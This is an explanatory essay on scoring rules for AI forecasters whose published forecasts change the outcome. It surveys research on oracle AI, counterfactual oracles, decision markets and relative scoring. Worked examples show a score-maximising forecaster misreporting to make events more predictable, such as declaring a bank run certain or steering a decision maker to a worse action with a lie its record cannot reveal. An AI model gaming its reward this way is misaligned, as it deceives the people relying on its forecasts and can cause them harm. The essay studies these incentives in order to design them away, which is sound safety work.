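# Scoring several AI forecasters when their forecasts can change the outcome

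## Why a forecaster paid for accuracy may try to change the outcome

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a probability forecast a numerical score based on what then happened. Institutions use scoring rules to pay forecasters, to rank them and, when the forecaster is a computer model, to train it. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known rule in 1950 for weather forecasts, and economists and psychologists later adopted the method. The method assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, which is true for weather but often false elsewhere. If people read that inflation will be high, they may buy goods before their money loses value, and prices rise. A forecast of crime in a district can change where the police patrol, and so how much crime occurs. Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the probability of the outcome it describes.

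Performative forecasts matter for AI safety because one proposal for keeping very capable systems safe, called oracle AI, is to let them only make forecasts. Such a system would still affect the world through the people who act on its answers. AI forecasts are now good enough to act on. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) also puts the best systems level with top human forecasters, though its human baseline dates from 2024. The company FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi wherever its AI's forecast differs from the market price, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial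 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may try to change the outcome, even when there is only one forecaster and one question. Researchers have proposed two ways to address this problem. The decision maker (the person or institution that asks for the forecast and acts on it) can ask what would happen under each available action, or can score several forecasters against each other.

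### What a scoring rule pays for

Let p be the probability that a forecaster reports for some event, and q the probability it believes. The Brier rule charges the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so a lower number is better. Weighting the two cases by q and 1 − q gives

expected Brier loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report appears only in the first term, which is zero when p = q. The Brier rule is therefore strictly proper, meaning that if the report cannot affect the event, reporting the true belief gives a better expected score than any other report. The log rule is also strictly proper. Its score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and developers minimise the negative of this score when they train large language models on text.

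The second term, q(1 − q), is the loss an honest forecaster still expects. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance and zero for a certainty. Under the log rule, the honest forecaster's expected scores in the same cases are −0.69, −0.33 and 0. If nobody can influence q, this term only reflects how hard the question is. A forecaster that can influence q can also improve its score by moving q toward 0 or 1, which makes the question easier.

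Every strictly proper scoring rule has that second term. Write G(q) for the expected score of an honest forecast when the true probability is q. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed in 2007 that a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex G, a curve that bends upwards throughout. The expected score for reporting p when the truth is q is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. A false report therefore lowers the forecaster's expected score by the gap between the curve and that line. If the curve were straight, there would be no gap and the forecaster would have no reason to report honestly. But the same curvature also makes the expected score highest when the outcome is certain, at one end of the scale at least. Symmetric rules such as Brier's give the same expected score to an honest forecaster whether the event is certain to happen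 or certain not to.

### A forecast that moves its own target

If a forecaster publishes the probability p, the true probability of the event becomes f(p), where f is called the response function. A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after publication, so that f(p) = p. When forecasts can change the outcome, it is natural to call a report honest if it is a fixed point, because the forecaster's belief about the event depends on what it publishes.

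Suppose an AI model publishes the probability that a young company will raise its next round of funding, and investors read the forecast. If the model reported 0, some investors would still come forward, and the chance would be 30%. If it reported 1, the publicity would raise the chance to 80%. In between, the chance rises linearly with the forecast, so a forecast of p leads to a probability of f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The forecast equals the resulting probability only at p = 0.6, the fixed point, where the expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

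Replacing q with f(p) in the formula above gives the loss from any other report. The squared terms cancel, leaving 0.3 − 0.1p. The loss falls steadily as the report rises, so the best report is 1.

| Report p | True probability f(p) | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
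| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

By moving from 0.6 to 1, the forecaster loses 0.04 in accuracy but gains 0.08 because the event has become more predictable. Its report is now 20 percentage points too high, and a forecaster that knows f can work this out in advance. To raise its score, it has given the decision maker a false number and changed the company's prospects. The log rule, whose penalty for unwarranted certainty has no upper limit, reduces this distortion but does not remove it. Under that rule, the report with the highest expected score is about 0.82, which makes the true probability about 0.71.

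The calculation would be the same if the event were a famine, because the score depends on how predictable an outcome is, not on whether people want it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes the extreme case, a danger to human life, which arises because people are easier to predict when they are dead.

### How general the problem is

The straight-line example is close to the normal case, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function that has only that fixed point but under which some other report scores better. This happens even though a change in the report always moves the true probability by less than the change itself.

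The construction starts with the case f(p) = p, where every forecast fulfils itself. Every report is then accurate, so the forecaster can choose whichever probability the curve G rewards most. The construction then adds a slight pull, which moves the true probability from each report towards the chosen fixed point. The forecast that G rewards more is now slightly wrong, but if the pull is weak enough, the penalty for the error is smaller than the gain. The funding example has this form, with a pull of one half.

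Their other main theorem concerns how often honesty happens to be optimal. If the rule and the response function are smooth, the best report, when it lies strictly between 0 and 1, must satisfy

g′(p) · (p − f(p)) = f′(p) · g(p),

where g is the slope of G, and g′ and f′ are the slopes of g and f. On the left is the marginal cost of the error, and on the right the marginal gain from influence. At a fixed point the left side is zero, so the right side must be zero too. That requires either that f be exactly flat there, so that a small change in the report has no influence, or that G be exactly flat there, which under the Brier rule happens only at p = 0.5. If nature draws f from a sufficiently smooth random distribution, this coincidence has probability zero.

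The theorem establishes that an error exists, but a decision maker will care more about its size. By the same equation, the gap between report and truth equals f′(p) times g(p)/g′(p), so a forecast with little influence can have only a small error. For a question with two outcomes, the bounds that Oesterheld and colleagues derive come to half the steepest slope of f under the Brier rule and about 0.22 times that slope under the log rule. In the funding example the slope is 0.5, so the bounds are 0.25 for the Brier rule and 0.11 for the log rule. The actual gaps are 0.20 and 0.11, so the log rule's gap almost exactly matches its bound.

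A report can be nearly correct after publication and still lie far from the fixed point. When the slope of f is close to 1, almost every forecast nearly fulfils itself, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that the report with the highest expected score can then be near one end of the scale while the only fixed point is near the other. A decision maker who checked such a forecaster's record would find it well calibrated, but couldn't tell from it that the forecaster had chosen, from many almost self-fulfilling forecasts, the one with the highest expected score.

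Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with two outcomes, the gap between report and truth can be made as small as one likes if G grows exponentially with p at a high enough rate. However, the stakes then vary enormously across the scale. To hold the error to one percentage point in the funding example, a rule of this family must penalize a small misreport near two thirds roughly 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. An employer could hardly pay people that way, and training a model on such a score would do little to make it accurate in the middle of the scale. They also prove that every rule with equally tight guarantees has this fault. With three or more outcomes, even this impractical solution is unavailable. Some error remains under every proper rule, and for weak influence it grows at least in proportion to the slope of f.

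Simulations give a rough sense of how far the best-scoring report is from the true distribution. One study generated 1,000 random linear response functions over five outcomes and computed the best report under the Brier rule for the 948 on which the computation finished in time. The average distance between the report and the true distribution was 0.10, and the median was 0.076. This is the Euclidean distance between two lists of five probabilities, so it does not translate directly into percentage points on one outcome. Nobody knows how strongly or in what way real events respond to forecasts, and random linear functions are a poor guide to that.

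When there are several fixed points, a forecaster can be honest and still choose the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while depositors read the newspaper. Their response function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the lower risk of a run. Applying the Brier rule to their function shows that a forecaster that need not be honest does best by reporting that a run is certain, which makes the run 94.6% likely and cuts the expected loss to 0.054. The exponential rules would keep the report close to a fixed point, but they reward the highest one most, which here is a 0.9 chance of a run. Swapping the labels of the two outcomes would reverse that preference, but the decision maker would then be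 building its own wishes into the rule, which scoring the forecaster on accuracy was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Fining the forecaster for misreporting

Human experts face penalties besides a poor score. For example, a court can demand a bank's documents and find out what its analysts believed. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits of this kind to a model with two outcomes. The further a forecast is from the probability before it was published, the more likely the forecaster is to fail the audit and be fined.

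Chan studies two kinds of influence. Under drift, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. The funding example is this model with an original probability of 0.6 and a drift of one half. Under reversion, a confident forecast pulls the event back towards even odds, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because everyone expects the candidate to win. In both models, reporting the original probability is the best choice under any strictly proper rule only if that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. When the original probability is between 0.5 and 1, the forecaster does best to overstate it under drift and understate it under reversion.

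Raising the fine reduces the error but does not eliminate it. Suppose the expected fine in the funding example is k(p − 0.6)²/2, where k is the severity of the audits. Chan's formula then gives a best report of 0.6 + 0.1/k, as long as this is below 1. With k = 1 the forecaster reports 0.70, and with k = 10 it reports 0.61. A small move away from 0.6 adds almost nothing to the expected fine, because the penalty is flat at its minimum, while the gain from influence grows in proportion to the move.

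Chan proposes not paying for accuracy at all. The forecaster receives a fixed fee and faces only the risk of an audit, so its best report is the original probability. This suits a salaried analyst better than an AI model, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. To tell a false report from a true one, the auditor also needs some independent knowledge of the probability that the decision maker wanted to learn from the forecaster.

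### Whether a trained model would behave this way

All these results concern a forecaster that chooses its report to maximize its expected score, taking into account how the report affects the outcome. Ordinary training does not obviously produce such a forecaster. Suppose a developer trains a model by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. After the model publishes a forecast and the outcome is known, the update moves the forecast towards that outcome. The update treats the outcome as fixed and has no term for how a different forecast would have changed the probability of each outcome.

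Oesterheld and colleagues show that, on average, such updates stop only at a fixed point, and that under further conditions they converge to one. In a simplified version of the process, each new forecast equals the true probability that resulted from the last one. In the funding example, a first forecast of 1 makes the true probability 0.8, so the next forecast is 0.8. The forecasts after that are 0.7 and 0.65, and they continue towards 0.6. In the bank example, the same process would end at 0.1 from any starting forecast between 0.1 and 0.6, and at 0.9 from any between 0.6 and 0.9. The process isn't directed at causing a run, but it can still lead to one from a poor starting forecast.

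Hudson lists four ways a model could still come to influence the outcome. The most direct is a search inside the model that considers many candidate forecasts and picks the one with the highest expected score. A developer may build this search in, or the model may acquire it in training because it helps with hard questions. If the search also accounts for how readers will react, it will find the report of 1 in the funding example, even if no training update ever rewarded influence itself.

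Selection among models can have the same effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines population-based training, in which a developer trains many models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of models from the best fifth. A model whose forecasts happen to make its own questions easier scores well, so its parameters spread, regardless of what the gradient updates did within each copy. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a search over training settings works the same way if it keeps the one with the best total score. According to Hudson, economic competition between forecasting products may also work this way.

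Developers can also abandon the kind of update that protects against influence. Hudson considers powerful models produced by some process other than gradient-based updating. But some gradient-based updates also lack the protection, because it depends on which quantity the gradient measures. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* gives the example of policy gradients, a common reinforcement learning technique in which the model tries out reports and training makes the better-scoring ones more frequent. In the funding example, this would favour 1 over 0.6, because 1 scores better on average. The same is true of a model that learns by trial how well each possible report scores and then gives the best one.

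The remaining possibility, and the hardest to judge, concerns how a forecaster generalises from its training. A developer may train it only on past events, which no forecast can alter. A model that tries to match its report to what will happen and a model that tries to get the best score then give identical answers, so training does not favour either one. Their answers differ once people begin to act on the forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson are somewhat hopeful, because a model that never gained anything from influence in training may never learn to seek it, and would then report fixed points. Hudson also sees a risk, because the model may have learned to pursue the score and may know, once deployed, that it can affect the outcome.

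## Choosing what to ask, and what a single forecaster can be made to reveal

A decision maker who cannot be sure how a forecaster generalises from its training can still choose the question. There are three main options:

- What will happen?
- What would happen if nobody read this forecast?
- What will happen if I take action a?

Asking only what will happen requires nothing extra, but it leaves the forecaster's incentive to influence the outcome fully in place. The question is safe when the correct answer doesn't depend on whether anyone knows the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, also accept questions where publication changes the probabilities but not which answer is best, such as which stock will rise most, if publishing the forecast only widens the lead of the stock that would have risen most anyway. They advise most strongly against questions where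 the forecaster can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it.

### Asking about a world without the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a forecaster, the counterfactual oracle, that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. In all other cases, the forecaster receives zero and its operators shut it down before they read the answer. Because the forecaster can gain only by being accurate when its answer has no influence, its best report is the expected outcome given an erasure.

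This forecast is honest, but it describes what happens when nobody sees it, and people usually do see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero when the forecast was hidden, but not when people saw it. For a company that would have earned 6, a fully trained network forecasts 6, and once people read this the company earns 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true after publication.

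A decision maker sometimes needs a forecast that turns out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the case of someone who asks about future risks and hopes the warnings will prevent them. But a warning about what would happen if nobody read the forecast doesn't show which response would work.

The method also requires erasing some answers, because the forecaster learns only from erased cases. At an erasure rate of 1%, it takes about a hundred questions to produce one training example. The automated system must be able to measure the outcome, and the forecaster must not be able to manipulate it. A question about whether a medical treatment works, for example, is suitable only if doctors are prepared to test the treatment even if the answer is erased. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a design that avoids real erasures, which occur only in the model that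 the AI system uses for planning.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn the decision maker against putting the same question to a second forecaster after an erasure, because the first forecaster may expect this and predict a world in which people read the second answer.

### Asking about each action

If the question states what people will do after reading the forecast, the forecast cannot change the outcome of that action. It can still influence which action the decision maker chooses, which is the purpose of asking. The counterfactual question is the special case in which the stated action is to carry on as if the forecast did not exist.

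*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that conditioning can also make a correct forecast possible where none existed. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half, and an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. A forecast above one half then makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so every forecast is wrong. Forecasts conditional on whether the government imposes distancing can be correct, because the probability of an outbreak under each policy is the same whatever the forecaster reports.

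Their general condition is that every causal path from the forecast to the outcome passes through the action. If we know only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only when this condition holds. In the funding example, an investor could ask for the company's chances if she invests and if she doesn't. This works if only she reads the answer. If other investors read it too, their reactions form a second path, so she must either keep the forecast private or specify their behaviour in the question.

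A forecaster can also influence the outcome when the question describes an action loosely. Suppose a diner asks how likely he is to love his lunch if he has a burger and if he has a pizza, but doesn't specify the restaurant. If the forecast for the burger is 0.5, he crosses town to an independent restaurant, where he loves half the burgers. If it is 0.1, he goes to the nearest chain, where he loves one in ten. Either forecast would be accurate, but the expected Brier loss is 0.25 at the independent restaurant and 0.09 at the chain, so the forecaster does better by sending him to the chain. Naming the restaurant in the question removes most of this freedom, and naming the exact dish removes more. But with 20 restaurants and 30 dishes at each, the diner would need 600 forecasts.

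### Forecasts that nobody checks

Even when the actions are described precisely, the decision maker takes only one and never learns whether the forecasts for the others were right. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, a good outcome has probability 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. The decision maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast and pays the forecaster by the log rule.

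If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes action 1, and the expected score is log 0.5 = −0.693. Suppose the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for action 1 and the true 0.25 for action 2. The decision maker now takes action 2, and the expected score is 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.562. The lie raises the forecaster's score and halves the chance of a good outcome. Nobody can detect it from the forecaster's record, because only the forecast for action 2 can be checked, and that forecast is accurate.

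A forecaster may also tell such a lie because it can earn more by correcting the forecast for one action than for another. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders successively revise a forecast for each action and earn money for improving on the previous forecast. The market cancels all trades on actions not taken. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who uses such a market to choose between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. A trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she corrects only A's forecast, the manager hires B, her trade on A is cancelled and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and she expects to be paid for the correction.

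Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem goes beyond the log rule. In Hudson's restatement, no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when combined with the max decision rule, under which the decision maker always takes the action whose forecast outcomes it likes best. A scoring rule is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes does not change the scores. It is quasi-strictly proper if a forecaster maximises its expected score only when the decision maker takes the truly best action and the forecast for that action is honest, and if honesty about the other actions never lowers the score.

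With two outcomes, the curve G bends upward and, by symmetry, is equally high at q and 1 − q, so its lowest point is at q = 0.5. An action that succeeds half the time is therefore always worth less to the forecaster than one that succeeds a quarter of the time, although the decision maker prefers the first.

The symmetry condition matters because a scoring rule without it can give higher scores for outcomes that the decision maker wants. That removes the obstacle, but the decision maker must build its preferences into the score. Hudson regards this requirement as a serious drawback for AI systems, because people find it hard to specify what they value.

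### Taking every action some of the time

Chen and colleagues keep an ordinary scoring rule and change how the decision maker chooses. After receiving the forecasts, the decision maker draws an action at random, giving each action a a positive probability d(a). It then scores the forecast for the chosen action and divides the score by d(a). The forecast for action a is scored with probability d(a), so the division cancels that probability in the expected score. The expected total is the same as if the decision maker had tested every forecast, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing the actions' probabilities.

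Suppose that in the earlier example the decision maker takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. An honest report then has an expected score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.26. Reporting 0.2 for action 1 lowers this to −1.48, because the false forecast may now be tested, and its score is weighted heavily when it is.

That weight makes the payments erratic. In most rounds the honest forecaster scores −0.70, but if the decision maker draws action 2 and the outcome is good, it scores −139. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision maker who wants strict incentives for honesty about every action must give every action some chance of being chosen. If one had probability zero, two forecasters who disagreed only about that action would expect the same score from any given report. Chen and colleagues also show that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without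 limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. With a budget of $100 and an unweighted payment of up to $1 for each action, every action needs a probability of at least 1%, so the budget can cover at most 100 actions.

The decision maker must also be willing to carry out whatever action it draws. Chen and colleagues concede that this isn't credible even in their hiring example, since managers prefer to hire the faster developer. It is much less credible when an action might kill people. If a forecaster expects the decision maker to draw again rather than take such an action, it can treat the action's probability as zero and misreport freely. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data, since an action with a probability of one in a million comes up, on average, once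 in a million decisions.

### Paying the forecaster with shares in the result

A firm that wants good advice can instead give its adviser shares. The adviser then gains when the firm does well, and so has a reason to recommend the best action. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, apart from edge cases, every payment scheme that makes both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast optimal has this form. They assume that the decision maker always follows the recommendation and never randomises.

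A fixed number of shares gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the best action, but no reason to state how well it expects that action to turn out. To learn this too, the decision maker can sell shares at a rising price. Suppose a good outcome has a utility of 1 and a bad one a utility of 0. A forecaster that reports m buys m shares for a total of m²/2, and each share pays 1 if the outcome is good. If the true probability is q, its expected profit is mq − m²/2, which is highest at m = q. The profit is then q²/2, or 0.125 for action 1 and 0.031 for action 2 in the earlier example, so the forecaster recommends action 1 and reports 0.5. Othman and Sandholm's theorem does not apply to this scheme because it is not symmetric, as the forecaster earns 0.5 from a certain success and nothing from a certain failure.

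With two outcomes, the expected utility determines the whole forecast. With three or more, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the decision maker can strictly elicit only the best action and its expected utility, which no longer determines the rest of the forecast. For example, one action might yield a utility of 0.5 for certain, and another 0 or 1 with equal chances. If the scheme paid more for an accurate description of the certain result, the forecaster would recommend that action even if the gamble were slightly better. The expected utility is therefore the only feature of the forecast that the payment can depend on. A decision maker who also wants to know the risk of a disaster cannot be sure that the forecaster will report it correctly.

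The decision maker doesn't have to write down its utility function in advance, but it must judge how good the actual outcome was. Hudson objects that the outcome may change the decision maker's values or its ability to report them honestly. A capable AI model that owns shares in the result would also gain by making that judgement more favourable through means other than good advice. Larger payments don't solve this. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) shows that higher stakes can outweigh an adviser's limited private interest in a decision, but not its ability to influence the evaluation of its own report, because the gain from that influence grows with the stakes.

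Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their result to several experts, in the general case where an expert's information could still change any part of the decision. No expert may profit when the project fails, so the mechanism must rule out bets against the project. It also cannot pay experts, as prediction markets do, according to how far they change the decision maker's beliefs. An expert whose information turns out to be useless still expects a positive payment.

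### Adding or isolating a payment for accuracy

The problem becomes harder if the decision maker does not simply take the action with the best forecast. Suppose a ministry will replace its training scheme with an expensive new one only if the forecast gives the new scheme at least a 95% chance of success. The true chance is 90%, against 50% for the old scheme. If the forecaster is honest, the ministry keeps the old scheme and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 95%, the ministry adopts the new scheme and the expected loss is only 0.0925. The forecaster therefore does better by overstating the chance of success of the scheme that the ministry adopts.

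Boeken and colleagues use constructions of this kind to prove a broader impossibility result about ordinary scoring rules that can give a somewhat wrong forecast of an easy question a better score than an honest forecast of a hard one. The Brier and log rules are examples. No such rule makes honesty optimal for every way of choosing actions, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Choosing actions at random does not help unless the decision maker also reweights the scores.

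They offer two solutions. The first applies when the decision maker takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecast. The decision maker pays the forecaster the utility of the outcome plus a small bonus for accuracy. Utility and the bonus are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the decision maker multiplies the bonus by a weight smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions. The bonus is then too small to make a worse action attractive, but it still makes it strictly best to forecast all the outcomes of the action taken honestly. In the earlier example the gap is 0.25, so a weight of 0.2 on a Brier bonus is safe. The forecaster expects 0.65 from honesty and 0.41 from steering the decision maker to action 2.

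This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which covers schemes that must also work when two actions are almost equally good. Boeken and colleagues assume that the decision maker knows in advance a minimum gap between how good the actions are, and suggest that this is plausible for a choice such as whether to carry out a risky operation. But with 101 actions, at least two must be within 0.01 of each other, so the bonus has to be very small.

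Their other solution, which does not use utility, is for the decision maker to estimate the uncertainty term of the expected Brier loss, q(1 − q), and subtract it, leaving only the error. Boeken and colleagues give an estimator that is correct on average whenever the decision maker observes at least two independent outcomes of each action it takes, all under the same forecast. With exactly two outcomes of one action, each recorded as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, their formula reduces to subtracting the forecast from each outcome and multiplying the two differences. The expected value of this product is (p − q)².

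The method works even if the forecast affects the outcome in other ways, as long as a correct forecast exists. In the funding example, the expected penalty would be 0.04 for a report of 1 and zero for the fixed point of 0.6. But the company raises its next round only once, so there is no second outcome to observe. The method suits decisions that an institution repeats many times, such as which treatment to give to similar patients.

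It also leaves the forecaster indifferent about which action the decision maker takes. In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the honest report and the false report of 0.2 both have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying but doesn't lose either. Subtracting a second forecaster's score on the same outcome also removes the term q(1 − q), without repeated trials, and Hudson's mechanism for two or more forecasters relies on this.

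## Scoring forecasters against each other

A relative score is a forecaster's own score minus the average score of the other forecasters on the same question. If there are n forecasters, and s(pᵢ, o) is the score that a strictly proper rule gives to report pᵢ when the outcome is o, forecaster i receives

s(pᵢ, o) − (sum of the other forecasters' scores) / (n − 1).

Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 to an event, and it happens. Their Brier losses are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, and each forecaster's score is its loss with a minus sign. A forecaster's relative score is its score minus the average score of its rivals. The third forecaster's rivals lost 0.205 on average, so its relative score is 0.205 − 0.04 = 0.165. The first two receive −0.15 and −0.015. Relative scores on a question always add up to zero, so when one forecaster's relative score rises, the others'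 must fall by the same total.

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed scores of this kind, in which each forecaster is paid their own score minus the average score of the others. They wanted the scoring to treat all forecasters alike, favour neither outcome and make honest reporting each forecaster's best strategy. They suggested using it for bets among several people and for surveys with a fixed budget. The organiser knows the total cost in advance. Johnstone (2007), in *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, describes the forecasters as sharing a reward pool whose size the organiser sets in advance, possibly at zero.

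A forecaster that cannot influence the event does best by reporting honestly. Its report has no effect on the other forecasters' scores, so subtracting them from its own score does not change which report is best for it. For the same reason, Hudson allows the decision maker to add any payment that depends only on the other forecasters' reports.

Hudson proves that if all forecasters know the true probabilities, each has an expected relative score of zero in any equilibrium, meaning any set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own. With two forecasters, this holds because one that expected less than zero could copy the other and get exactly zero. Human experts who expect to gain nothing have little reason to take part, so they may need a separate payment, and Kilgour and Gerchak allow for a subsidy to each forecaster. This problem does not arise for an AI model in training,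 which cannot decline to take part.

### What cancels and what remains

When forecasts can change the outcome, a forecaster's report affects its rivals' scores as well as its own. Let A report a and B report b, and let q be the true probability of the event after any influence the forecasts have had. A's expected Brier loss is (a − q)² + q(1 − q), and B's is (b − q)² + q(1 − q). A's expected relative score is B's loss minus its own:

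(b − q)² − (a − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which gave a lone forecaster a reason to make the event more predictable, has disappeared. A gains nothing by turning a coin toss into a near certainty, or by making the event harder to predict, because either change affects both forecasters' scores equally.

Under every strictly proper rule, subtracting B's expected score from A's also cancels the part that depends only on the true probability q. The expected score for reporting p is G(q) − D(q, p), where G(q) is the expected score for honestly reporting q, and D(q, p) is the gap at q between the curve G and its tangent at p. If A reports a and B reports b, the difference between their scores is therefore D(q, b) − D(q, a). Under the Brier rule, the gap is the squared difference between the report and q. Under the log rule, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability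 distribution is from another. With more than two forecasters, the average gap of A's rivals replaces D(q, b).

Influence can therefore raise A's relative score only by increasing B's error relative to A's own. Rearranging the Brier version shows how much A stands to gain:

(b − q)² − (a − q)² = 2(a − b)(q − m), where m is the midpoint between a and b.

If the two reports are equal, the result is zero whatever the value of q. If A reports 0.7 and B reports 0.6, A gains when q rises and B gains when it falls. A rise of ten percentage points gains A 0.02, while a lone forecaster that had reported 0.7 would gain 0.04. The incentive to influence the event is proportional to the difference between the two reports, so it persists when one forecaster knows less than the other.

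### Publishing one forecast and hiding the others

Suppose a decision maker simply wants to know what will happen and intends to publish the answer. It asks A for a forecast p and publishes it. B sees p and then submits its own forecast, which the decision maker keeps secret until the outcome is known.

B's forecast can't influence anything, because nobody reads it in time. B therefore does best to report the true probability given that people have read p, which is f(p). Its error is then zero, and A's relative score becomes

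−(p − f(p))².

This is highest when p is a fixed point. In the funding example, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, A's best report is now 0.6, whereas a lone forecaster's best report was 1.

| A's report p | True probability f(p) | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | A's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
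| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

Reporting 1 still minimizes A's loss, but it lowers B's loss even more. The best report is the same under the log rule.

The relative score imposes the same expected penalty as Boeken and colleagues' method of observing two outcomes. B's loss replaces the second outcome, so the event only has to happen once. But the decision maker needs a second forecaster that can accurately predict how readers will respond to the first forecaster's report.

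B must also see A's report before answering. Suppose B reports 0.6 without seeing it. If A then reports 1, the true probability becomes 0.8, which is 0.2 away from both reports, so A loses nothing by exaggerating. If readers responded any more strongly, A would gain by exaggerating.

Hudson has proved two results about this kind of question that are not in the published paper on joint scoring. The first covers any number of forecasters, as long as the decision maker says in advance whose report it will publish and the others answer after seeing that report. If at least one fixed point exists, all forecasters report the same fixed point in every equilibrium. If several fixed points exist, no forecaster prefers one to another, because each gives everyone a relative score of zero. A fixed point always exists if f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the true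 probability jump.

In the bank example, an honest lone forecaster scored by the Brier rule would prefer the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 to the third, 0.6. Under the relative score, all three are equally good.

### When any forecaster's report may move the outcome

Hudson's second result is that if the decision maker draws the published report at random, at least one forecaster can have a reason to abandon a fixed point when the others report it. For every fixed point other than an even split between the outcomes, this happens under some continuous response function that has that fixed point.

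A forecaster can gain by leaving the fixed point even when the decision maker is equally likely to publish either report, if the response function is steep around that point. Suppose that near 0.5 the true probability is f(p) = 0.5 + 1.5(p − 0.5), so readers overreact to any departure from even odds. B reports the fixed point, 0.5, and A reports 0.7. If the decision maker publishes A's report, the true probability becomes 0.8. A is then off by 0.1 and B by 0.3, which gives A a relative score of 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. If the decision maker publishes B's report, the true probability stays at 0.5 and A scores −0.04. On average, A gains 0.02 by leaving the fixed point.

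Publishing the average of the two reports gives A the same gain. The average is 0.6, so the true probability is 0.65. A is off by 0.05 and B by 0.15, and the difference between the squares is again 0.02. More generally, if f has slope k around the fixed point and A moves its report by d, A's expected relative score is

(k − 1)d².

In the funding example the slope is 0.5, so A loses by any move. When the slope k is above 1, A gains from any move within the steep part, so it again has an incentive to influence the outcome. A continuous response function can't stay that steep over the whole scale, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. If its slope is above 1 at one fixed point, it must have another fixed point on each side. Such functions describe situations that can tip either way, such as a bank run.

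A forecaster can gain from a large move away from a fixed point even where the slope there is below 1. When the decision maker publishes the average m, the earlier formula gives A a relative score of 2(a − b)(f(m) − m). A therefore gains whenever readers' reactions to m put the true probability on A's side of it. Suppose two forecasters predict the bank run and B reports the fixed point 0.9. If A reports 0, the published average is 0.45. Between the fixed points 0.1 and 0.6, the true probability is always below the published one, so a run is now less than 45% likely. This is closer to A's report than to B's, so A wins. Here A's move makes a run less likely, but A would have the same incentive if it made a run more likely.

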